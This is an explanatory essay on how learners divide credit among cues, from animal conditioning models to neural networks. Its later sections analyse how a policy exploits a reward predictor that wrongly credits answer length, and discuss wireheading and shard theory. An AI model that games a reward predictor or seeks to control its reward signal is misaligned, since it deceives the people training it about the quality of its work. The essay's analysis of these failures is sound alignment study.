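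How much credit cues gain and lose may depend on time more than on trials. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* describes an experiment where one group of mice received 20-second cues that always ended in food, and another received 10-second cues that ended in food half the time. Both groups earned one reward per 20 seconds of cue. If each presentation counts as one trial, the cues should reach weights of 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second, and overexpectation should lower them to 0.5 and 0.25. But the probability of reward did not affect learning, summation or overexpectation. The delta rule can fit this result if it updates the weights every few seconds during the cue instead of once per presentation.

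### Does the original credit survive?

The most serious objection to the delta-rule account is that the lost responding can return without any further reward. Rescorla found in 2006 that rats' responding to a cue partly recovered with time after overexpectation training, and he reported in 2007 that a change of surroundings could also restore it. Terao and colleagues observed recovery in crickets given four compound trials, which preferred the odour more a day after training than immediately after it, though still less than the control groups did. Crickets given three compound trials showed no clear recovery.

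The delta rule cannot produce this return of responding after a delay, because its weights change only on trials. Rescorla proposed that overexpectation works like extinction, where responding also returns after a delay. On this view, the animal keeps the original association and learns a new, inhibitory one, which depends more on time and place.

A small change to the delta rule shows how this could work. Each cue gets an excitatory weight and an inhibitory weight, and its prediction is the first minus the second. Positive errors raise the excitatory weights and negative errors raise the inhibitory ones. After overexpectation training, A and B each have an excitatory weight of 1 and an inhibitory weight of 0.5. If half the inhibition fades by the next day, each cue alone predicts 0.75. The compound then predicts 1.5, so another compound trial with the usual reward would lower both predictions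 again. Terao and colleagues note that Wagner's later SOP model also allows an animal to hold both associations, but that faster fading of the inhibitory one is an extra assumption.

Cochran and Cisler (2019), in *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning*, offer another explanation for why responses return. Their learner keeps a separate set of weights for each hidden state the world might be in, and applies a delta rule to each set according to the probability it assigns to that state. If its predictions become bad enough, it adds a state. The new state divides the current reward equally among the cues present, so in overexpectation A and B would each start with a weight of 0.5 in the new state, while their weights in the old state would stay close to 1. Immediately after the compound trials, the learner would assign most of the probability to the new state and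 predict 0.5 for A. After a long delay, it would assign the two states equal probability and predict about 0.75.

Changing the reward gradually could distinguish these two explanations. Cochran and Cisler cite an animal experiment in which a gradual transition to extinction led to less recovery than an abrupt one, presumably because the animals never inferred a new state. An experimenter could start by rewarding the AB compound with 2 and lower the reward to 1 in small steps. The latent-state model would predict less recovery from overexpectation. If inhibition instead fades with time, the gradual change should make little difference, because the total inhibition would be about the same.

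Responding to B can also return after training with A alone. In another experiment, Blaisdell and colleagues gave rats overexpectation training and then presented A 200 times without shock. These rats became more afraid of B than rats that had received 200 presentations of a different cue. The delta rule predicts that B's weight should have stayed at 0.5, because B was absent. Gershman shows that a learner that tracks its uncertainty can reproduce the result. It learns from compound training that the two weights add up to 1, so when A turns out to predict nothing, it assigns the credit to B. It can do this without having stored B's original credit.

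Blaisdell and colleagues argue instead that B's association with shock never weakened. They favour the comparator hypothesis, on which A suppresses responding to B most when both cues predict the shock at the same moment. They tested this by changing only the timing of the shock after A. In one experiment, the shock had always come at the end of A and B, and they delayed it until five seconds after A ended. In another, they made the opposite change. After either change, rats showed more fear of B than rats whose shock timing stayed the same.

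Removing the delay should, if anything, have strengthened A, so a learner that transfers credit between the two cues should have given B less credit or the same amount. The result is therefore good evidence that some of the loss was in the rats' responding, not in what they had learned. But each group had only 12 rats, and in other studies, extinguishing a companion cue has sometimes failed to restore responding after related procedures such as blocking.

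The experiment with silenced dopamine neurons is hard to explain by a comparison made at test. Like the stimulation that prevented blocking, the silencing had ended by the time of the test, so it must have changed what the rats had stored. This supports the shared error as an explanation of the loss, but it does not show whether the rats overwrote the original credit or added an inhibitory association to it.

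A program that follows the ordinary delta rule does overwrite the credit, because it stores a single number for each cue. If overexpectation leaves A and B with weights of 0.5 each, neither a delay nor extinction of B will raise A's weight. It rises only on trials where A is present and the cues together predict less than the reward received. At a learning rate of 0.2, it takes eight rewarded trials with A alone to bring the weight back above 0.9.

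## Learning rules that divide credit differently

An ordinary delta-rule learner stores one number for each cue and updates it with a fixed learning rate, only on trials that include the cue. Researchers have relaxed each of these restrictions, mostly to explain results that the Rescorla-Wagner model gets wrong. Some of the new rules let later evidence correct a division of credit that the delta rule would keep, while others add new ways for a cue to lose credit.

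### Attention that changes with experience

In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a cue's salience is usually fixed by physical properties such as loudness. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals also learn how much attention each cue deserves. *Why shared attention vectors fail* (2026), a study of attention in network models of learning, describes salience in his theory as acquired through a cue's history of predictive success. Attention to a cue rises if the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls if it does no better.

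Mackintosh also gave up the shared error. Each weight moves towards the reward independently, at a rate set by attention, so cues compete only for attention. After training on eight long stories, the reward predictor has a weight of 0.94 for length and 0 for correctness. On the first factual answer, with a learning rate of 0.3, the delta rule raises the weight of correctness by only 0.02, while Mackintosh's rule raises it by 0.3 because the learner has not yet had any reason to ignore correctness. Blocking begins only on later trials, after attention to correctness has fallen.

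In Pearce and Hall's (1980) theory, a cue instead holds attention while the outcomes that follow it are surprising and loses it once they are predictable. The size of the shared error on earlier trials, regardless of sign, determines how fast the animal learns about the cue on the next trial. The animal therefore learns normally about a new cue on its first trial in this theory too.

Both attention theories predict no blocking after a single compound trial, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts it from the start. Azorlosa and Cicala (1986), in *Blocking of conditioned suppression with 1 or 10 compound trials*, use this difference to test the theories. Their first experiment found blocking after ten compound trials, which all three theories predict. Kamin's blocked rats learned a little about the added light on the first compound trial and nothing measurable after that, as the attention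 theories predict. But to know whether they learned a normal amount on that first trial, we would need to compare them with rats given one compound trial and no earlier training.

Better evidence for learned inattention comes from later learning about a blocked cue. In an experiment published in 2000, students diagnosed fictitious patients. They first learned that symptom A meant one disease, and then that A and B together meant the same disease, which blocked B. Next, they learned that A, B and a new symptom together meant a second disease. For comparison, they learned a similar combination in which a fresh symptom, E, replaced B. When B and E later appeared together, the students chose E's disease more than twice as often as B's.

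The delta rule predicts no preference, because neither B nor E had any weight for the new diseases when that training began. Familiarity did not explain the result either, because a symptom that had appeared just as often as B, but without a diagnosis, did not show the same disadvantage.

Attention to a cue can also increase when its outcomes are inconsistent. Gershman notes that animals learn faster about such cues, which Pearce and Hall's rule predicts and Mackintosh's does not. Mackintosh's rule also fails to predict overexpectation, because it computes a separate error for each cue. Pearce and Hall's rule predicts overexpectation after a delay, because trained cues receive little attention on the first compound trial and the surprise has to restore it. In the crickets, cues lost credit after three or four compound trials but not after one or two, which fits this rule slightly better than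 the delta rule. But the crickets had received only three or four pairings with each cue, so the cues may not have lost much attention before the compound trials began.

Ignoring B was a poor strategy for the students, because B helped to predict the second disease even though it carried no information about the first. *Why shared attention vectors fail* argues that a model with one attention value per cue fails when a cue predicts some outcomes but not others, and it proposes a separate value for each outcome. A predictor with a single reward output avoids this problem, but one with separate scores for accuracy and style might learn to ignore length for one score when length still mattered for the other.

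### Tracking uncertainty

Suppose A and B are rewarded together until each has a weight of 0.5, and then A is rewarded alone. A delta-rule learner raises A's weight to 1 and leaves B's at 0.5, but people often lower their estimate of B, an effect called backward blocking. This is sensible because A explains the whole reward and there was never separate evidence for B.

Dayan and Kakade, in *Explaining Away in Weight Space*, account for this with a Kalman filter, an engineering method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements. The learner assumes that the reward equals a sum of true weights plus noise, and that the true weights may drift. It stores an estimate of each weight, a variance that measures its uncertainty about that weight, and a covariance for each pair of weights. Let Σ be the table of variances and covariances and σ² the variance of the noise. Without drift,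 each trial makes these changes:

**k** = Σ**x** / (**x**ᵀΣ**x** + σ²)

**w** ← **w** + **k** δ

Σ ← Σ − **k** (Σ**x**)ᵀ

The error δ is still the shared error, but the gain **k** replaces the learning rate and can differ between cues. If all variances are equal and all covariances are zero, the correction has the same direction as the delta rule's.

One trial of each kind is enough to show backward blocking. Suppose both weights start at 0 with a variance of 1 and no covariance, and σ² is 1. On the first AB trial, each gain is 1/(2 + 1), so a reward of 1 raises both weights to 1/3. Each variance falls to 2/3, and the covariance becomes −1/3. The negative covariance means that if A's true weight is higher than estimated, B's is probably lower.

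A then appears alone and is followed by a reward of 1. The error is 2/3, the gain for A is 0.4, and the gain for B is −0.2, so A rises to 0.6 and B falls from 0.33 to 0.2, although B was absent. The table shows the same calculation after 20 compound trials, alongside a delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3.

| Trials with A alone | Delta rule: A | Delta rule: B | Kalman filter: A | Kalman filter: B |
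|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

Dayan and Kakade simulated 20 trials of each kind with drifting weights and found the same pattern. If the weights do not drift, the filter's estimates depend on which trials occurred but not on their order, so 20 trials with A followed by 20 with AB would also leave B at 0.04. In the diagnosis experiments, forward and backward blocking did not differ reliably in size, which favours the filter over the delta rule.

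The filter cannot divide credit correctly without data that separate the cues. After 20 compound trials, it splits the credit evenly, as the delta rule does, but it also tracks how uncertain that split is. The variance of the *sum* of the two weights has fallen from 2 to 0.05, while the variance of their *difference* is still 2. Such a learner could flag its division of credit as uncertain and request a trial with one cue alone.

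The negative covariance explains several other results. Gershman's simulations reproduce the recovery of overshadowed and blocked cues after their companions are extinguished. They also cover a conditioned inhibitor, B, whose partner A is rewarded only when B is absent. Extinguishing A makes B less inhibitory, whereas the delta rule would leave B's negative weight unchanged. The variances explain why animals learn slowly about a cue they have often met without consequence. Each exposure reduces uncertainty about the cue's weight, which lowers the gain. The filter also predicts that a pause before conditioning restores some of the learning speed, as it does in animals, because uncertainty grows as the true weights drift.

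The filter could also explain why the students learned slowly about B. After 20 trials with AB and 20 with A, B's variance is 0.09, compared with 1 for a new cue, so B's gain in later training is much smaller. Showing a symptom without a diagnosis gives no information about the symptom's weight, so its variance should stay high. Learned inattention and reduced uncertainty are therefore hard to tell apart in this experiment.

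The filter cannot explain why surprising outcomes speed up later learning, because its variances depend only on which cues occurred. Gershman suggests that the learner might also estimate how fast the weights drift and treat large errors as a sign of rapid change. Backward blocking is also less universal than the filter implies. Dayan and Kakade call it robust, particularly in people, but note that it does not appear in every procedure with animals and that few experiments measure it precisely enough to choose between rules.

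A filter with 1,000 cues must also store 500,500 variances and covariances. Richard Sutton's 1992 version kept only the variances, so it does not produce backward blocking. Dayan and Kakade instead approximate the full set with a network that learns which cues tend to occur together. The network predicts reward from the original cues but uses a transformed version of them to change the weights. Dayan and Kakade suggest that an animal without connections between a given pair of cues would learn about that pair like an ordinary delta-rule learner.

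An alternative that needs less computation, which Gershman credits to Van Hamme and Wasserman, also changes the weights of absent cues but does not track uncertainty. It can lower B's weight during the trials with A, but it does not predict that people will later learn slowly about B. In the diagnosis experiments, people did learn slowly about B after both backward and forward blocking.

### Competition when the animal responds

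The comparator hypothesis, which places cue competition in the animal's responding, has a simple mathematical version. Each cue gains strength with its own separate error, and the animal also learns which cues occur together. When X then appears alone,

response to X = V_X − k c V_A

where V_X and V_A are the strengths of the two cues, c is the strength of the link between them, and k is a constant between 0 and 1. After long training with AX, all three strengths are 1. If k is 0.5, the response to X is 0.5, which looks like overshadowing. Extinguishing A then raises the response to X from 0.5 to 1 without any further learning about X.

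The comparator hypothesis therefore explains the same recoveries as the Kalman filter, which changes the stored weight of X when A is extinguished. Under the comparator hypothesis, that weight is 1 throughout, so knowing it would not be enough to predict X's effect on behaviour.

Blocking is harder for this simple version to explain. After enough compound trials, V_A is 1 whether or not A had earlier training, so blocked and control animals should respond alike. But Kamin's rats still showed blocking after 24 compound trials. Later versions of the hypothesis add more comparisons, but they still have difficulty explaining the dopamine experiments.

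### Compounds as cues in their own right

Suppose that cues A and B are each followed by a reward of 1 when presented alone, and by no reward when presented together. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, the delta rule's weights settle at 1/3 each. The rule then predicts a reward of 2/3 for the compound, which is never rewarded, and 1/3 for each cue alone.

The usual remedy is to add a configural cue, which is present only when A and B occur together. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the learner predicts all three kinds of trial perfectly. But the added cue also competes for credit in ordinary training. If all weights start at zero, the three cues are equally salient, and only rewarded AB trials occur, A and B each end with a third of the credit instead of half. The number of possible combinations also doubles with each new individual cue, so a designer cannot include them all when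 there are many cues.

In John Pearce's theory of learning about whole compounds, each pattern of cues passes some of its strength to similar patterns. A and B each have a similarity of one half to AB, and none to each other. After A is trained to 1, AB already predicts 0.5 and has to gain only 0.5 more. B alone gets half of that gain, or 0.25. Without the earlier training, AB gains 1 and B gets 0.5. The blocking index is therefore 0.5, however long the learner trains.

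Pearce's theory predicts no overexpectation in the standard experiment. If A and B each predict 1, each contributes 0.5 to the compound's prediction, which totals 1 and matches the reward given. The theory fits experiments where animals respond no more to a compound than to its parts, but not the loss of responding after compound training in rats and crickets. It explained several results on relative validity and human causal judgment better than the Rescorla-Wagner model did. Animals and people may therefore learn about both the parts and the whole, in proportions that depend on the task.

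Gershman points out that some neural networks form their own configural features in a hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output. The designer of such a network no longer decides which cues compete.

### Credit for earlier cues

The Rescorla-Wagner model treats a trial as one event. Sutton and Barto (1987), in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, replaced it with a learner that updates its weights from moment to moment and predicts the reward still to come. The error compares successive predictions:

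δ = r + γ v(next moment) − v(now)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0, this is the ordinary prediction error. Otherwise, a rise in predicted reward can give credit to the cues that preceded it, before any reward arrives.

An early cue can therefore take credit from a later one that already predicts the reward perfectly. Suppose each trial has two moments. Cue A is present at both, cue B only at the second, and a reward of 1 follows. Earlier training has given B a weight of 1, and A starts at 0. When B comes on, the prediction rises by B's weight, and A gets credit for the rise because it was the only cue present at the first moment. When the reward arrives, the summed prediction is too high and both weights fall. The next time B comes on, A regains the weight it lost, but B does not.

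With γ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, A's weight rises from 0.59 after ten trials to 0.82 after 20 and 0.98 after 50, while B's falls from 0.70 to 0.38 and then 0.04. In ordinary blocking, B would keep all of its credit.

This result depends on how the program represents time. If it codes the early and late parts of A as two separate cues, only the late part is present with B when the reward arrives. B already predicts that reward, so B keeps its weight of 1, and the weight of the early part of A also rises to 1. In *Evaluating the TD model of classical conditioning*, Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012) treat the moment-to-moment representation of a cue as a central assumption of the TD model and compare three representations.

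In *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987) tested the effect in rabbits. The response was the movement of the inner eyelid before a mild shock near the eye. One group of eight first had four days of training with B, a half-second tone or light that ended in the shock. For the next 12 days, A came on two seconds before the shock and stayed on until it arrived, with B in the final half-second as before. Earlier training with B only slightly reduced learning about A. But the rabbits' responses to B alone fell from about 77 per cent of test trials to about 53 per cent, even though B still preceded every shock in training.

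In a second group, A was shorter and ended a full second before B began. These rabbits' responses to B fell from 81 to about 40 per cent. Kehoe and colleagues were testing an earlier model, published by Sutton and Barto in 1981, which in simulations predicted a decline only when the cues overlapped. The model could still be right if a trace of A lasts after A ends. Neither group's decline was as complete as in the two-moment example above. No group continued with B alone, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the decline A caused. The few unshocked test trials with B each day may have contributed.

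Temporal-difference learning still changes only the weights of cues that occur. Gershman combines it with the Kalman filter to explain an experiment by Denniston and colleagues, in which rats first received a shock after the compound AX. The experimenters later used X in place of the shock to condition a new cue, Z, and this worked better if they had first extinguished A. Explaining this result requires both parts of the model, because the covariance raises the weight of X while A is extinguished, and the temporal-difference error passes X's new value on to Z.

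### Gradient starvation

Many networks predict a probability instead of an amount. Let m be the sum of the weighted inputs. The predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and training with the standard loss for such predictions changes each weight by

α (y − p) xᵢ

where y is 1 or 0. The term y − p is again a shared error. For an example with y = 1, the error is 0.5 when m is 0, 0.12 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. A loss of this kind saturates: once the network predicts an example well, that example barely changes any of the weights. (Reward models for language models usually train with a saturating loss too.)

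A feature that the network learns quickly can therefore remove most of the error before a slower feature has gained much. Suppose a slow feature has an input value of 0.2 on every positive example and the learning rate is 0.1. By itself, the feature takes about 2,100 examples to contribute 2 to m. If a fast feature with a value of 1 is always present too, the slow feature contributes only about 0.2 after the same number of examples. This is overshadowing, with the same shares of credit as in the linear case. Here, though, the error never quite reaches zero, so both contributions keep growing, but extremely slowly.

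Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues analysed this effect in 2021 under the name gradient starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that their theorem shows that the stronger one feature is, the less the trained network responds to another, but that they did not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. The theorem therefore describes the network after training, not the training process that the name refers to.

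More recent work gives clearer support for the competition than for any single mechanism. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* argues that coarse patterns in images act as the strong feature, and that a network can learn from fine detail once those patterns are removed from the training set. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats competition between simple shortcuts and more complex rules as already established. One study it cites analyses a network that learns a shortcut before an "exclusive or" rule, which is true when exactly one of two cues is present. Learning this rule is the same problem as rewarding A and B separately but not together, so it requires a configural feature, whereas the shortcut is available from the start.

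*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) comes closest to observing starvation directly. It tracks the size of the gradient reaching each type of data in networks that learn from linked items with more than one type, including images. With only a shared objective, the gradient rose at first, then shrank as the dominant type removed most of the joint error. An auxiliary objective kept the weaker type learning. These results do not prove starvation, because gradients shrink in any successful training and an extra objective adds gradient of its own. But the order of events is what competition over a shared error would produce. The study also found that sending all the data through a shared part of the network weakened the image gradient, so competition over the error did not cause all of the loss.

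*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the term to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It assumes, and reports evidence, that the loss curves much more steeply in directions related to syntax than in those related to meaning. If the remaining errors are of similar size, syntax dominates the gradient and meaning improves slowly. This is closer to the slow correction of credit between two highly correlated cues than to blocking. In the paper's quadratic approximation, progress in one of these directions doesn't reduce the error in another, so at a fixed learning rate the network would learn semantic features just as slowly without competition from syntax. Blocking and slow learning can both leave a network relying on superficial features, but longer training is more likely to help when slow learning is the only problem.

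### Blocking in trained attention models

A network can also form associations within a single input, without changing its trained weights. In a transformer, attention does this by retrieving information from earlier parts of the text. Linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, stores the information in a running table that links each "key" to a "value". Qiao compares several rules for writing to this table. A Hebbian rule adds every new pairing in full. DeltaNet's rule adds only a share of the error, which is the difference between the new value and the one the table already predicts for that key. This is the Rescorla-Wagner model with keys as cues and values as outcomes.

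A shared error in the writing rule guarantees blocking in the equations alone, but a trained network could learn to represent its inputs in a way that hides blocking. Qiao therefore trained small networks to recall random pairs of cues and outcomes, with no conditioning experiments in the training data. Qiao then ran the networks through a blocking experiment that ended with a test of their response to the added cue, B.

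Qiao measured blocking in two ways. The first compares the direction of the network's output with that of the outcome. The second presents B with another cue that predicts a different outcome and measures how far B shifts the response away from that outcome. The figures for trained networks come from one-layer models.

| Writing rule | Blocking index, bare equations | Blocking index, trained | Second test, trained |
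|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting (delta) | 0.942 | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| Pearce-Hall | 0.999 | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Hebbian | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| Hebbian with decay | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.040 |

The rules with an error term show blocking in both tests, and the others show little or none. Blocking is much weaker in the trained networks than in the bare equations, though the two are not strictly comparable. The first test measures only the direction of the output, so it can miss a weaker response that points the same way. The trained error-correcting networks also rescale their keys, which reduces blocking. With two layers, the first test gave an average index of 0.101 for the delta rule, but most of that came from one of only three runs. Qiao therefore relies on how the rules rank, not on the size of the effect.

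The networks also matched the delta rule's predictions about extinction. Unrewarded trials removed 96 per cent of the learned response in trained one-layer delta networks and none in Hebbian ones. In animals, the lost response often returns after a delay, but it did not in the networks. Two-layer delta networks at first seemed to recover about 8 per cent of the lost response, but the figure fell to 0.3 per cent after Qiao controlled for a general bias towards the outcome and for untrained positions in the input.

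The Pearce-Hall version of the rule gives each cue its own learning rate, based on that cue's past errors. In a controlled test, it updated an unreliable cue about 1.7 times as fast as a reliable one. But it did not improve accuracy on a task designed to reward this ability (0.755, compared with 0.759 for the ordinary delta rule). Training left the setting that controls the effect close to zero. In the one-layer association models, the setting became slightly negative, the direction Mackintosh's theory would predict, but Qiao did not run a task that could confirm this interpretation.

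The experiments are small, with at most two layers and artificial tasks, and the results depend on how the cues are coded. With dense random codes, the first test showed almost no blocking under any rule. Standard softmax attention, which takes a weighted average of stored values, has no exact counterpart among the conditioning models. It showed no blocking in the direct simulation and a blocking score of only 0.014 in the second test after training, although it was the most accurate rule on Qiao's main tasks. If a language model that uses softmax attention shows blocking among the examples in its prompt, the cause should therefore differ from the one in DeltaNet.

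Qiao's comparison covers only this fast memory within an input. Gradient descent trains a network's permanent weights separately, using the error of the combined output, whichever kind of attention the network has. A softmax network that shows no blocking within a prompt can therefore still have learned during training to give a redundant cue most of the credit.

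## Acting on a reward predictor that credits the wrong cue

If every answer a reward predictor learns from is both correct and long, it can give length half the credit and still predict each reward perfectly. The split matters once the predictions guide choices. In many AI systems, designers train a second program, called the policy, to write answers with a high predicted reward. Nothing in that training ensures that the answers are still both correct and long, so if length is easier to achieve than correctness, the policy learns to write long answers.

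### From predicting to choosing

Let correctness (C) and length (L) have weights of 0.5 each, with length now measured as a multiple of the usual length of a training answer. A correct answer of the usual length scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The people who gave the rewards would have given a wrong answer 0, but its predicted reward is 2 × 0.5 = 1 at twice the usual length and 1.5 at three times, which is more than any answer in the training data scores.

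Even a little misplaced credit can matter if the wrong cue is easy to produce. Suppose the policy has a fixed amount of effort, and each unit of effort always produces the same amount of a given cue. The policy then scores highest by putting all its effort into the cue that raises the score most per unit of effort. With weights of 0.9 for correctness (C) and 0.1 for length (L), that cue is length whenever a unit of length takes less than a ninth as much effort as a unit of correctness.

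If each further unit of correctness or length takes more effort than the last, the policy divides its effort between the two. Let c be the degree of correctness, which is also the true reward, and l the length. If correctness takes ½c² of effort and length takes a tenth as much, ½ × 0.1 × l², the score minus the total effort is highest at c = w_C and l = 10w_L.

| Weight of C | Weight of L | Correctness chosen | Length chosen | Predicted reward | True reward |
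|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 8.11 | 0.1 |

All four pairs of weights predict the original training answers perfectly. They differ only in what they lead the policy to produce.

Selection alone has a similar effect, even if the policy never changes. Suppose the policy writes 16 answers and submits the one with the highest score. Quality and length are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score gives each a weight of 0.5. Choosing by true quality would give an answer whose quality is 1.77 above average, on expectation. Choosing by score lowers this to 1.25, or to 0.56 if length's standard deviation is 3. The training data could not have revealed this loss, because it depends on how the policy's own answers vary. These figures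 are calculated from assumed values, not measured in experiments.

### Combinations that training never tested

A policy can also exploit weights that are right for each cue separately. Suppose ten features of an answer each earned a reward of 1 when they appeared alone. Each gets a weight of 1, so the predictor scores an answer with all ten at 10. Training covered only ten of the 1,023 possible combinations, and the highest-scoring combination is the least like any of them. If the maximum reward is 1, the true reward for that answer is at most 1, and it could be 0 if the features conflict.

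A policy can also raise its score by leaving something out. In an earlier example, every long correct answer contained references, and references ended up with a weight of −1. A policy that drops them from such an answer raises its score from 1 to 2. People might well prefer the version with references, but the training data contain no comparison from which the predictor could learn this.

### Frozen, retrained and self-selected data

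Whether such errors last depends on what the predictor learns from next. A frozen predictor keeps its errors because its designers fit the weights once and then train the policy against them. Further policy training can then keep raising the predicted reward while the true reward falls.

Suppose people rate some of the policy's new answers, and the predictor trains on the ratings at a learning rate of 0.2. A wrong answer of twice the usual length has a predicted reward of 1 but receives 0. With an error of −1 and an input value of 2, L falls by 0.4, to 0.1, so this one answer removes four fifths of L's misplaced credit. At three times the usual length, the correction would overshoot and take L to −0.4. Beyond about 3.2 times, repeated corrections would grow instead of shrinking.

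The repair can stop early, though. With C at 0.5 and L at 0.1, a correct answer of the usual length scores 0.6 and the padded wrong answer scores 0.2, so the policy returns to correct answers. These receive a reward of 1, and learning splits the shortfall of 0.4 equally between the two cues, raising C to 0.7 and L to 0.3. The padded answer would now score 0.6, against 1 for the correct one, so the policy doesn't choose it and nothing lowers L again. If the policy later became able to write answers four times the usual length, a wrong one would score 1.2. To finish the repair, the designers would have to keep rating some long wrong answers after the policy had stopped favouring them.

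Retraining also works less well when the unwanted cue carries real information about quality. The earlier predictor gives 0.25 of the credit to a checker's noisy estimate of quality and 0.5 to polish. If the policy adds the same extra polish to every answer, a retrained predictor can cancel the resulting rise in score by lowering the weight of the setting. Polish keeps its weight of 0.5 because more polished answers are still better on average, so adding yet more polish would raise the score again. If the extra polish instead varied from answer to answer, independently of quality and with a variance of 4.5, retraining would reduce the weight of polish to 0.09.

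Retraining can even take credit from cues that deserve it, through overexpectation. If the answer with all ten features earns 1 instead of the predicted 10, the error is −9, and at a learning rate of 0.1 each weight falls from 1 to 0.1. The predictor now scores that answer correctly, but it predicts 0.1 for an answer with only one feature, which would still earn 1.

An agent that learns only from its own choices may never discover this, because it would keep combining all ten features and the reward would match its prediction every time. Jerker Denrell and James March described a related problem in 2001 as the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and would never again sit on even a cold one. They showed that learners who repeat what has gone well become biased against options that did badly at first, especially risky and unfamiliar ones, because they stop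 collecting evidence about those options.

A delta-rule agent shows the same bias. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.4, another gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the agent always picks the option with the higher predicted reward. If the risky option's weight starts at its true average of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, two rewards of 0 in a row lower the weight to 0.32, and the agent never tries that option again. With any constant learning rate, the weight keeps fluctuating, so it eventually falls below 0.4 and the agent switches permanently to the worse option. This usually takes far longer at a rate of 0.02. Denrell and March likewise found that slower learning reduces the bias, but it also makes learners stay longer with poor options.

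An agent that learns from its own choices therefore corrects too much credit much better than too little. It tends to use a cue with too much credit, and it discovers the mistake if it ever uses that cue without the valuable one it was paired with. It tends to avoid a cue with too little credit, so that mistake can last indefinitely.

An agent that tracks its uncertainty could choose more informative trials. After 20 long correct answers, the Kalman filter described earlier predicts a reward of 0.98 both for another such answer and for a wrong answer twice as long, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 1.43 respectively. If the agent subtracts one standard deviation from each prediction, it chooses the correct answer, but it never tests length alone and so never corrects the credit it gives to length. If it adds one standard deviation instead, it tries the wrong answer, receives no reward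 and learns from the result.

### Byrnes on thought assessors

Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, treat learned reward predictions as the source of what an agent wants. Steven Byrnes applies this idea to a hypothetical AI that learns as he believes the brain does. In his model, one part of the brain generates thoughts, including plans. Learned predictors, which he calls "thought assessors", estimate what each thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste, pain or a good result overall. Hardwired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem use these estimates to keep or discard the thought, and they also supply the signals that train the assessors. An agent can want only things it has concepts of, and which of those things it wants depends on which concepts have gained credit.

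Byrnes's basic rule is that whatever thought is active when the training signal arrives gets the credit. A man who is thinking about a television programme when a stranger punches him could come to expect pain whenever he thinks of the programme. Byrnes suggests that the brain mostly prevents this by moving attention to the pain before it assigns credit. He adds that some assessors may receive only certain kinds of information. Rats easily learn that a sound precedes a shock or that a taste precedes nausea, but they do not easily learn that a sound precedes nausea or that a taste precedes a shock, perhaps because the assessor for nausea receives information about tastes but not sounds.

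In this account, once a concept predicts the training signal, the prediction error disappears and other concepts stop gaining credit, so the first adequate predictor stays unless a better one comes along. Byrnes calls this "finders keepers" and thinks it is related to blocking. The delta rule is consistent with both the effect and its relation to blocking.

No cue predicts reward better than reward itself. If an agent has an accurate concept of its own reward signal, a predictor that gives this concept a weight of 1 and every other concept 0 makes no errors. An agent with those weights would try to control the signal directly, which researchers call wireheading. A more accurate reward predictor could therefore give such an agent worse values, so Byrnes doesn't want the assessors to match the reward signal perfectly, although they have to match it well enough for reward to shape what the agent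 wants.

Byrnes's assessors also learn at different times from an ordinary delta rule. In an unchanging situation, the hardwired circuits often treat an assessor's estimate as correct, so there is no error and the credit stays the same. The credit changes when those circuits override the estimate. Byrnes gives the example of a schoolboy with a fear of heights who stood on top of a 12-foot ladder, terrified, for more than ten minutes before the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. A delta rule that counted each uneventful minute as a trial would predict a gradual decline. The sudden change fits an override better, but it is one man's recollection, and Byrnes admits that his explanation is speculative. Both accounts imply that the boy had to climb the ladder to lose the fear.

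Byrnes says that reward credit responds strongly to first-hand experience and hardly at all to hearsay. He has read about the effects of cocaine, yet the thought of taking it leaves him mostly unmoved. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that inference can revise values directly. For example, someone who wants a donut wants it less after reading that it has 600 calories. On this view, reward signals are observations that help a learner infer what is valuable.

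The donut example does not settle the disagreement. Reading the label may only add "600 calories" to the thought, and if that concept already has a negative weight, the total falls without any weight changing. A more informative test is whether the person still wants the donut less after forgetting the label.

### Shard theory on what reward strengthens

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory starts from a different kind of learning, in which reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A "shard" is a learned computation that influences decisions in certain situations. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) gives the example of rewarding an agent for picking up trash. The reward strengthens the agent's routines for recognising trash, looking for it and putting it away, so the agent may come to value clearing up trash without valuing reward.

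Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, also from 2022, describes a hypothetical robot trained to care about diamonds. The robot first learns concepts by prediction and imitation, and then receives a reward when it goes near diamonds. It could learn to approach shiny objects instead, so the designers swap other objects for the diamond and penalise the robot for approaching them. Like the long wrong answers, these trials separate the misleading cue from the reward.

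A penalty affects a delta-rule predictor more than a missing reward does. If a shiny diamond gives a reward of 1 and other shiny objects give 0, "diamond" ends with a weight of 1 and "shiny" with 0. If the other objects give −1, the weights are 2 and −1. The predictor would then score a dull diamond at 2, higher than any diamond in training.

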